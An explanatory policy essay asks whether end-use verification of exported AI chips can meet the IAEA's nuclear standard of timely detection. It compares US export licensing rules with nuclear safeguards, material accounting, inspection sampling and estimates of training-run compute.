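# Can end-use verification of exported AI chips meet the nuclear standard of timely detection?

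## Export controls on AI chips and nuclear safeguards: the two systems

The United States restricts exports of the computer chips that companies use to build and run advanced artificial intelligence. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to sell these chips to buyers in China, Malaysia or dozens of other countries. The licence limits where the chips may go and who may use them. Once the chips are abroad, the US government wants to detect any diversion in time to act. Diversion means moving a controlled item, or the use of it, to a place, user or purpose that the export authorisation does not allow.

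Diversion has been hard to detect. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a late 2024 working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that neither exporters nor Commerce officials could reliably tell who held AI chips after export, and that the government therefore applied its controls to harmless and dangerous buyers alike.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation within the United Nations system, has checked for over fifty years that countries with civilian nuclear programmes do not turn their uranium or plutonium into weapons. Its explicit standard is that inspectors should detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of material before the state could make a bomb from it. Chips differ from plutonium, but the standard is useful for judging export verification because a seller's government also gains little from learning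 about a diversion after the damage is done.

### AI chips and how to measure them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that these chips do AI work far better than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer because most of the arithmetic in AI can run in parallel. Engineers mount several AI chips, often eight, in a server with ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. A data centre is a building that houses hundreds or thousands of servers and supplies them with power and cooling.

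Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of learned numbers, the model weights, using an enormous body of text and other data. A single chip would take far too long, and the largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the work across thousands of chips joined by fast links. Serving the finished model to millions of customers also takes large numbers of chips. OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and it rented that capacity from other companies. A chip's owner and user are often different firms, so anyone verifying end use has to deal with both.

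Chips differ in speed, so a count of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The research group Epoch AI instead measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. By this measure, the world's stock of AI computing power had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

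US export rules measure AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives a matching conversion, with 790 million TPP equal to about 50,000 high-end chips. Licence applicants have to state the total TPP of all the chips in an export on the form.

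Both units measure theoretical peak speed and ignore how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which can matter as much as arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, which makes it better for many AI tasks. BIS now limits memory speed as well as TPP in at least one of its rules.

### The American system: licences, lists and checks

Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 on the US list of controlled goods. An exporter uses that entry and the destination to work out whether a sale needs a licence. BIS sorts destinations into country groups. The strictest for this purpose, group D:5, contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

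The current country coverage of US AI chip controls dates from 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for three country groups (D:1, D:4 and D:5) and, because of diversion risk, for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. US-headquartered buyers in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had stopped enforcing within months.

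A licence requirement still leaves open how BIS will decide. For most sales of advanced chips to China the policy is a presumption of denial. In January 2026 BIS moved one class of chip, the H200 and its equivalents, to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shows what licence conditions look like in practice:

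- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 (about 1.3 H100s) and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips over a network.
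- The applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Two of these conditions concern what happens after delivery, and both depend on the buyer's honesty. BIS commits to routinely confirming the applicant's certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", without specifying any.

In addition to the country rules, BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutions and people whom exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. The list works by name, and CNAS pointed out that a smuggler can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars in hours or days, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. In September 2025, BIS tried to reduce this weakness with a rule that extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed parties. Within two months it suspended the rule because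 of trade talks with China and moved the start date to 10 November 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

End-use checks are the part of the export control system closest to a nuclear inspection. BIS staff visit a foreign company either before a licence decision, to see whether the buyer is genuine (a pre-licence check), or after delivery, to confirm that the goods are there and in their declared use (a post-shipment verification). BIS makes a limited number of these visits each year, across all the goods it controls, not only chips.

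### The nuclear system: declarations, accounts and inspection

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and agree to let the IAEA verify, through its safeguards, that they keep this promise. Almost every state without nuclear weapons at the time joined. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the four that stayed out or later left went on to build weapons.

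Each state then declares the amount and location of all the nuclear material on its territory. For each facility, the IAEA receives an itemised list of the material's type, quantity, form and location, and any changes since the previous report. Analysts compare these lists with inspectors' measurements to see whether the amounts that came in, went out and remain add up. This bookkeeping, called material accountancy, is the core of the system. Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and instruments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, cites more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals worldwide.

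According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the IAEA reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year by comparing what the state reports, what inspectors find, and what the agency learns from open sources and other governments.

The hardest part of nuclear safeguards is detecting material that a state never declared. According to Baker's history, the older safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. The stronger safeguards that followed, under agreements called Additional Protocols, make it politically much easier to inspect suspect sites. Baker found no known major failure of the stronger version. This is encouraging, but there have been at most a few known attempts at serious cheating under it, and undetected attempts can't be counted.

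The nature of nuclear material also makes inspection easier. Weapon-usable material is rare, gives off radiation, and is the hardest ingredient of a bomb to obtain. The IAEA can therefore define its standard in physical terms, using a "significant quantity" of material, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and a "conversion time" for turning it into weapon parts.

### Who has consented to what

The two systems differ most in whose promise they verify. IAEA inspectors check whether a state is keeping its own promise, on its own territory, under an agreement it signed. If the government turns the inspectors away, the refusal is itself a warning sign and may breach the agreement.

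An export licence binds companies. The exporter makes certifications to BIS and the buyer gives assurances to the exporter, but the country where the chips end up may have made no commitments. American law still applies to the chips there. For example, the new licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese customers also covers later resales and transfers within a foreign country, and according to Morrison Foerster it applies even if the current holder of the chip was not involved in the original sale. But a BIS officer abroad can inspect a warehouse only if the company and, in practice, the host government allow it. In China, the officer needs the cooperation of the state whose access to computing power the controls are meant to limit.

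A nuclear declaration covers all the nuclear material in a country, whatever its origin, while a chip licence application covers only a shipment. BIS can add up what it has licensed for export to Malaysia, for example, but no Malaysian authority has to account to it for all the AI chips in the country, including those that arrived through a third country or without a licence. Inspectors therefore have no national balance to check.

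Nuclear safeguards can fail even when a state has consented to them, as Iraq had when it ran a secret weapons programme. The IAEA also has no enforcement powers of its own, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects any equivalent body for AI to have the same limit. Export controls operate without the buyer state's consent, but they are not necessarily weaker for it, because the United States needs no treaty to enforce them. It can refuse the next licence, fine the exporter or make reporting a condition of the sale, and buyers who want more chips have a reason to accept these measures.

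### The idea of an "IAEA for AI"

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are older than the chip controls, but they became common in 2023, when the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international agency. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, describe Altman's idea as a body akin to the IAEA, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports a suggestion modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and oversees nuclear plants in the United States. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later also cited the IAEA as an example.

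Most of the detailed work that followed was about verifying a treaty. Baker (2023) drew on nuclear arms control to study whether states could verify an agreement on the training of large models. He concluded that the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators had managed, provided that governments developed ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's secrets and started with a limited system that they could expand later. Baker observed that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, which is a reason to take the present end-use checks seriously as a beginning, however limited they are. Baker and four co-authors returned to the problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six layers of verification.

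In a paper from a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Krawec matches 24 IAEA verification tools with possible AI counterparts and judges how feasible each would be, without arguing for or against an IAEA for AI. Krawec rates the feasibility of a shared database of open-source information as high, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission, and that of voluntary reporting by developers as medium. An itemised inventory of the hardware in a data centre, the counterpart of the nuclear material list, is rated low because no central body has the power to demand one. The low rating is right for a treaty but seems too pessimistic for exported chips, since BIS can already require information as a condition of a licence, at least from the companies that apply for one.

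Others reject the nuclear model altogether. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make the fullest case in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, that it has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium, and that its strategic value rises by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. They point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China as evidence that goods get past even tight controls.

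Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the nuclear analogy is better than its critics allow. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage notes that the world has nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes the most advanced chips, and only one ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines TSMC depends on. Brundage and the critics are partly talking about different stages. Concentrated production makes it easy to know how many chips left the factory, but does little to show where they are two years later. Smuggling shows that tracking after sale is poor today, but not that it could not be improved.

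Two of the objections do apply to export verification. If the value of computing power rises gradually, no quantity of chips is a natural equivalent of the material needed for a first bomb, so any threshold for a serious diversion will be partly a matter of choice. Chips are also hard to detect, because they emit nothing that a border guard's radiation detector could pick up. Even an inspector who finds every chip in its place would see, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) puts it, "no physical traces" that distinguish permitted from prohibited computation. Brundage adds that some dangerous steps in AI might take hours or less, whereas the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for about a year of warning.

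No international body with powers over chips is close to being created. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new organisation that would set standards for AI and verify compliance. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The same day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*). For now, any verification of exported chips will come mainly from the exporting country.

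### The six parts of the standard

"Timely detection" sounds like a single test, but a verification system can pass some parts of it and fail others. Six are worth keeping apart:

- Quantity: how much has to go missing before it matters. For chips this would be an amount of computing power, whatever the number of boxes.
- Time: how soon the new holder could put the diverted item to use. Detection has to come before that.
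- Accounts: whether anyone keeps a running record of what arrived, what left and what should still be there.
- Inspection: how often somebody checks the record against the physical goods, and how likely a check is to notice a loss.
- Completeness: whether the record covers everything that exists, including chips that nobody declared.
- Response: what the authorities can do with a warning once they have it, and whether enough time remains to do it.

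## How nuclear safeguards define timely detection, and how far they achieve it

The nuclear standard comes from paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, the model text for the IAEA's agreements with members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paragraph gives safeguards two objectives. One is to deter states from diverting material, since a state that tries it risks early discovery. The other is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or "for purposes unknown". Because of the words "purposes unknown", inspectors do not have to prove that a state is building a bomb. Plutonium that has left its declared use counts as diverted if the state cannot explain where it went.

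Paragraph 28 contains no numbers. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts that the agency left the figures to a panel of outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation. In 1977 the panel proposed figures for the amount of material that matters, how soon inspectors should detect its loss, the probability of detecting it, and the rate of false alarms. The panel described these as provisional guidelines for planning and judging inspections. The agency accepted them on those terms, so they are targets, and an inspectorate that misses them breaks no rule.

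### How much: the significant quantity

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for material lost in processing and machining, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction.

Besides the 8 kg for plutonium, the IAEA sets significant quantities for uranium, which depend on its enrichment, meaning its share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Uranium with at least 20% uranium-235 is high-enriched, and a significant quantity of it contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors, needs further enrichment before anyone can make a bomb from it, and the IAEA sets its significant quantity at 75 kg of uranium-235. The 75 kg figure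 is generous. Cochran calculated that an enrichment plant could turn 375 kg of uranium at the 20% boundary, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235, into about 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or roughly three significant quantities of high-enriched uranium.

Weapons experts have also long disputed the plutonium figure. Cochran's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that a technically capable state needs about 3 kg of weapon-grade plutonium for a 20-kiloton bomb, about the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, and that a beginner needs about 6 kg. It proposed cutting the IAEA's values for weapon-usable material by a factor of about eight. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, according to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. Moore explains that the IAEA has not changed its number because halving it would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the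 agency is chronically short of money. The significant quantity therefore partly reflects the agency's budget, and a state could in principle divert enough for a weapon while staying below the amount that inspectors plan to catch.

### How soon: conversion times and timeliness goals

Conversion time is the time a state needs to turn diverted material into finished metal bomb parts. In estimating it, the IAEA pessimistically assumes that the state has already built every plant it needs, rehearsed the process with harmless substitute materials, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate leaves out the time to move the material and to assemble the weapon.

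How much work it takes to make a weapon depends on the form of the material. Plutonium metal needs only casting and machining. Plutonium oxide must first be converted to metal, a modest chemical step. Used reactor fuel must be reprocessed, which means dissolving it and extracting the plutonium. Workers have to do this behind heavy shielding because the fuel is so radioactive. Low-enriched uranium has to go back through an enrichment plant.

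| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | one month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of either | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | three months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | one year |

The goals in the right-hand column determine how often inspectors visit. A store of separated plutonium needs a check every month, and a store of fresh low-enriched fuel needs one a year.

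The 2022 glossary keeps the significant quantities and conversion times in the table, but the timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition, which Cochran quotes. The 2022 definitions of detection time and of the timeliness component of an inspection goal contain no figures. The 2001 edition defined detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The IAEA now defines it as an estimate of the time available to detect one step on a state's route to a bomb.

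The agency also ties conversion times to the Safeguards Criteria, the inspection rules it wrote for each type of facility between 1988 and 1995. The criteria are based on the assumption that any state might already have the hidden plants it needs. They remain the main basis for inspections in states for which the IAEA has no tailored plan, and the 2022 glossary still links the frequency of inspection to "timeliness detection goals". The goals of a month, a quarter and a year are therefore still useful for judging the system, although the agency no longer defines timely detection by them everywhere.

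### Balancing the books

The timeliness goals concern abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity in a single action. A patient state can also remove a little at a time until the total reaches that amount, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. Interim inspections during the year look for abrupt diversions. The main means of finding protracted ones is the balance that a plant draws up after each full stocktaking, usually once a year:

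material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant's records show that it started the year with 500 kg of plutonium, received 8,000 kg and shipped 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the stocktaking finds 560 kg, 40 kg is unaccounted for.

How inspectors interpret the 40 kg depends on the kind of plant. A power reactor or a fuel store holds countable objects, such as sealed fuel assemblies, so the difference should be exactly zero. AI chips are also countable, which matters when the same arithmetic is applied to exports. A plant that dissolves, mixes or grinds nuclear material can never reach zero, because powder sticks to pipes and gloveboxes, some material goes out with the waste, and every measurement has an error. The IAEA publishes the error it expects in a year's balance for each type of plant: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for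 making plutonium fuel, 1% for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and 25% for a separate waste store.

A state that wanted to steal plutonium from such a plant could hide the theft in two ways. It could keep accurate records and let the stolen plutonium show up as material unaccounted for, hoping that inspectors would blame measurement error. Or it could falsify the records to list the stolen plutonium as still in its container, so that the books balanced. Inspectors would then have to open or measure the containers to detect the theft, because checking the arithmetic would not reveal it.

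### How many containers to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they take a random sample. The IAEA calculates its size with

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

where N is the number of containers, d is the number that a state would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity, and β is the chance of missing them all that the agency is willing to accept. The formula follows from a short argument. If inspectors check n containers out of N, each falsified one escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, and all d escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

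The detection probability is 1 − β if inspectors recognise a falsified container when they measure one. The IAEA commonly uses detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%.

A state that wanted to divert 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity, from a store of 200 cans holding 2 kg each would have to empty four cans and replace the contents. Inspectors would need to measure 88 cans for a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy, 32 for a 50% chance, and 11 for a 20% chance. If the significant quantity were 4 kg, the state would need to empty only two cans, and inspectors would have to measure 137 for a 90% chance, which would make the inspection more expensive.

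The state might instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 40 cans. A random sample of 12 cans would have a 90% chance of including a tampered one, but a simple radiation check would not detect that 10% of its contents was missing. The IAEA therefore distinguishes among cans that are empty or nearly empty, cans missing part of their contents, and cans missing only a small fraction. It checks some of the sampled cans with quick methods and a few with slow, precise ones.

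Inspections must also be hard to cheat. An operator with several plants could borrow material from one to cover a shortage at another on the day of an inspection, so that the same plutonium is counted twice. To counter this, the IAEA inspects linked plants simultaneously and makes short-notice inspections on random dates.

### A worked example: the large plutonium plant

In a plant that handles plutonium in bulk, the inspector also has to decide how large a discrepancy justifies an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more real losses but also produces more false alarms, which stop production and, if frequent, lead operators to ignore them. The advisory group's guideline was a detection probability of at least 90 to 95%, with false alarms in fewer than 5% of cases.

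Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to extract 8,000 kg of plutonium a year (800 tonnes of used fuel containing about 1% plutonium). At the 1% error the IAEA expects, the standard deviation of the annual balance, σ, would be 80 kg.

Suppose inspectors raise an alarm whenever more than 1.645σ, about 132 kg, is unaccounted for. Measurement error alone would then cause a false alarm in 5% of years. For a real loss to trigger the alarm 95% of the time, it must exceed the threshold by another 1.645σ, so the smallest reliably detectable loss is about 3.3σ, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) makes the same calculation but prints 246 kg, probably 264 with two digits swapped. A false-alarm rate of 1%, which the IAEA gives as typical, would raise the smallest reliably detectable loss to about 318 kg.

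A loss of one significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is only a tenth of a standard deviation of the measurement error, so the alarm would sound about 6% of the time, against 5% if nobody had taken anything. To meet the guideline through annual accounts alone, the plant would have to measure its plutonium to within about 0.03%, roughly a thirtieth of the expected error.

Drawing up the balance more often helps detect abrupt theft. The plant handles about 154 kg in a week, and a 1% measurement error on that is 1.5 kg. A loss of only about 5 kg would therefore reliably trigger an alarm, if we ignore errors in measuring what is still inside the equipment. Kuperman and colleagues report that the physicist Marvin Miller reached a similar conclusion in 1990. But they also report that emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant itself takes about a week. While the plant runs, operators can only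 estimate what is in the pipes, and one system for doing this at Rokkasho had an error of 6%. Slow theft is even harder to catch, because a miscalibrated instrument errs in the same direction every week and its errors accumulate over the year.

The IAEA has acknowledged that it cannot meet the guideline at large plants by accounting. According to Kuperman and colleagues, it adopted a looser target, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what measurement techniques could achieve. This target is a reasonable way to judge whether inspectors did their job properly, but meeting it does not show that nobody took a bomb's worth of plutonium.

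Several plants have had large discrepancies that took a long time to explain:

- At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the amount unaccounted for reached about 69 kg by 1994, mostly residue in the gloveboxes. The operator spent about $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and more than two years after the problem became public it had reduced the figure to just under 10 kg, still more than a significant quantity.
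- At the nearby reprocessing plant, Japan announced in 2003 that measured output since 1977 was 206 kg short of the estimated plutonium content of the fuel received. Within months it revised the shortfall to 59 kg.
- At THORP, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked for about eight months until 2005, spilling liquid that contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. European inspectors, whose timeliness standard was the same one month, did not notice. The company's own accountants saw the first sign.

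Nobody has shown that any of this plutonium went to a weapon, and the THORP material never left the building. A thief would also have had to get past cameras, seals and guards, which the THORP leak, inside a sealed room, did not test. The cases are still good evidence of the limits of accounting, and they occurred in Japan and Britain, which were cooperative countries with advanced equipment. Shirley Johnson, who led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, has said that the agency needs additional measures there because of these limits, including short-notice inspections. In 2014, Kuperman and colleagues wrote that those measures were not yet in place.

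### The critics: goals longer than the conversion time

Cochran's main objection is to the standard itself rather than to poor measurement in practice. The timeliness goal for plutonium metal is one month, but the IAEA itself estimates that converting the metal into bomb parts takes 7 to 10 days. If a state began the day after an inspection to gain the most time, inspectors could meet their goal and still arrive about three weeks after the parts were finished.

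Cochran checked the IAEA's conversion time for metal against the history of the Hiroshima bomb. Oak Ridge was still producing uranium for the bomb in mid-July 1945, and the last finished parts flew out of New Mexico on 26 July. Allowing two days for transport leaves Los Alamos nine days or less to make the final components, which supports the IAEA's estimate. For oxides and other compounds, Cochran accepts the one-week end of the range but thinks three weeks is too long, since a small team with the right equipment could turn several bombs' worth of compound into metal within days.

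The objection is weaker for other materials. The goals for irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium equal the upper end of the conversion range, so detection would be late only if the state converted the material faster than that. But Cochran argues that some states could. An Oak Ridge study concluded that a crude reprocessing plant could start four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium a week later. If a state built such a plant in secret before touching the fuel, inspectors would have only the final weeks to notice the theft.

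The same reasoning applies to uranium. Enriching natural uranium to weapon grade takes far more work than enriching fresh power-reactor fuel, which is already about 4% uranium-235. By Cochran's figures, a state that diverted fresh fuel and accepted some waste could cut the work by more than 80%. A hidden plant would then need 179 centrifuges of a modest type to produce a significant quantity in a year, compared with 1,084 if it started from natural uranium.

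Cochran also argues that better inspection could not make detection timely enough, because even a one-week detection goal would leave too little time for the agency's staff to write a report, its Board of Governors to consider it and the UN Security Council to act. Cochran concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or high-enriched uranium, or run enrichment or reprocessing plants.

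In *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?*, a paper for the IAEA's 2014 symposium, Gilinsky and Sokolski propose that the agency separate what it can safeguard from what it can only monitor. Safeguarding means detecting a diversion early enough for others to intervene, while monitoring means learning of it afterwards. Inspectors would keep visiting reprocessing and enrichment plants, but the agency would class these as monitored and stop implying that it could give timely warning of diversions there.

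All three critical papers have ties to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a US group led by Sokolski that has long opposed the spread of such plants, and the bans they propose go well beyond what the arithmetic shows. The arithmetic uses the IAEA's published figures and is hard to dispute. Its weak point is that it assumes the state has a complete, rehearsed and secret bomb factory waiting for the material. To rule that out, inspectors would have to check that the state's declarations are complete, which safeguards largely neglected until 1991.

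### Iraq and the search for undeclared material

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme at the end of the Gulf War exposed that neglect. Inspectors could not have found the programme by checking the accounts at Iraq's declared sites, because its material and equipment were elsewhere.

The Board responded between 1991 and 1993 by asking the Director General to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, and by reaffirming the agency's right to ensure that all peaceful nuclear material was under safeguards (IAEA, 2013). The agency then began Programme 93+2, a reform effort. Some of its measures fitted within existing agreements, and others needed new legal authority, which the Model Additional Protocol of 1997 supplied.

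A state with an Additional Protocol tells the IAEA about parts of its nuclear industry that ordinary accounts do not cover, such as uranium mines and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask for access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, on which laboratories can identify individual particles of uranium or plutonium. Centrifuge plants release traces that are hard to clean up, so these samples make it much riskier for a state to secretly enrich uranium to high levels in a declared plant. But inspectors are not allowed to systematically verify everything in a state's declaration, and they need the Board's approval before they sample air and soil over a wide area to search for hidden plants.

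If a country has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion, misuse of declared plants or undeclared activity there, it can draw its "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. For 2024, the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both agreements in force. For 61 others, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use. In mid-2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements had yet to bring an Additional Protocol into force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

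### The IAEA's answer: deterrence and planning for the whole state

The IAEA's reply to its critics begins with the second half of paragraph 28, under which safeguards should also deter diversion. A government has to weigh the risk of discovery before it diverts anything, and a 50% risk may hold it back even if inspectors would be a few weeks late. The IAEA calls this effect "essentially non-quantifiable" and expects it to grow as the agency gets better at detecting diversion. Gilinsky and Sokolski ask what remains of the deterrent if early detection is impossible. Some of it remains, because a state exposed late can still face sanctions or attack, but a government that expects to have a bomb by then has less reason to fear either.

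The fuller reply is the state-level concept, a term the IAEA first used in its report for 2004. Analysts map every plausible route by which a particular country could obtain a significant quantity in metal form, instead of planning inspections only plant by plant. One route might run from used fuel in a declared store, through secret reprocessing at a declared plant, to conversion to metal at a hidden workshop. Inspectors can catch the state at any of these steps. A country with neither a reprocessing plant nor a hidden workshop has to build them first, which extends the time available for detection from days to months or years.

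The IAEA sorts routes into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term (five years or more). Short routes and those involving separated plutonium, high-enriched uranium or sensitive plants get higher detection goals and more inspection. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped work out standard times for building and running a hidden plant. By mid-2025, the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, and the expected number of inspection activities fell or stayed the same for almost all of them.

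Some member states were uneasy about the change and asked for explanations. In response, the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014) states that the concept stays within the existing legal framework. The agency has written all its state plans on this basis since then.

The method addresses part of the criticism. A conversion time of days was never realistic for a country with a few power reactors and no fuel plants, and inspectors there make better use of their time looking for signs of secret construction than recounting fuel assemblies. But if a country has tonnes of separated plutonium and a skilled nuclear industry, the remaining steps to a weapon are short and easy to hide, and the critics' calculations still apply.

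Kuperman and colleagues object that lighter checks at declared plants are safe only if the IAEA can find every hidden plant and the state cannot send diverted material to a second country for processing. Both assumptions are doubtful. Cochran quotes a study by Miller which found that a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in about 500 square metres and probably draw less than 100 kilowatts. A building that size could pass for a small warehouse.

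The new approach is also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone could see that the old goal of one month was longer than the conversion time of 7 to 10 days. The targets for individual countries are in internal IAEA documents, so the public cannot tell whether the agency's goals for separated plutonium are now stricter or looser than one month.

Both the old timeliness goals and the new route analysis depend on inspectors having access. According to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*, by June 2026 inspectors had not visited some key sites in Iran for a year. Inspectors therefore cannot currently use either method to reach a conclusion about the material in Iran that matters most.

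## How much diverted computing power matters, and how soon it could be used

AI chips have no official equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium or its associated conversion times. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, defines breakout time as the time an actor would need to carry out a prohibited AI activity. It lists as open questions how long a state would need to build a covert data centre or start making AI chips in secret. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) nevertheless proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", arguing that computing power determines what an AI system can do much as the amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield.

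The nuclear method offers a way to get the numbers needed to apply that idea to exports. It involves deciding which use of the diverted goods to prevent, calculating the quantity that use requires, and estimating how long the new holder would need to put them to that use.

### How long a training run takes

Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The time it takes is

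time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some break down. At 35% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.1 × 10²² operations in a year. The middle column below shows how long a run of 10²⁶ operations would take at that rate.

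| H100s | 16-bit numbers, 35% utilisation | 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 33 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 11 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 9 years | 3 years |

The right-hand column uses the assumptions of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which calls them realistic but optimistic. Its times are almost two-thirds shorter than those in the other column because it assumes higher utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Both columns assume that all the chips run without interruption and that the first attempt succeeds.

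A run of 10²⁶ operations is close to the current frontier. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that some of these models advanced the frontier. The strongest Claude models may have used more. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 100,000 H100s five and a half months. The draft treaty puts the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, much lower, at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

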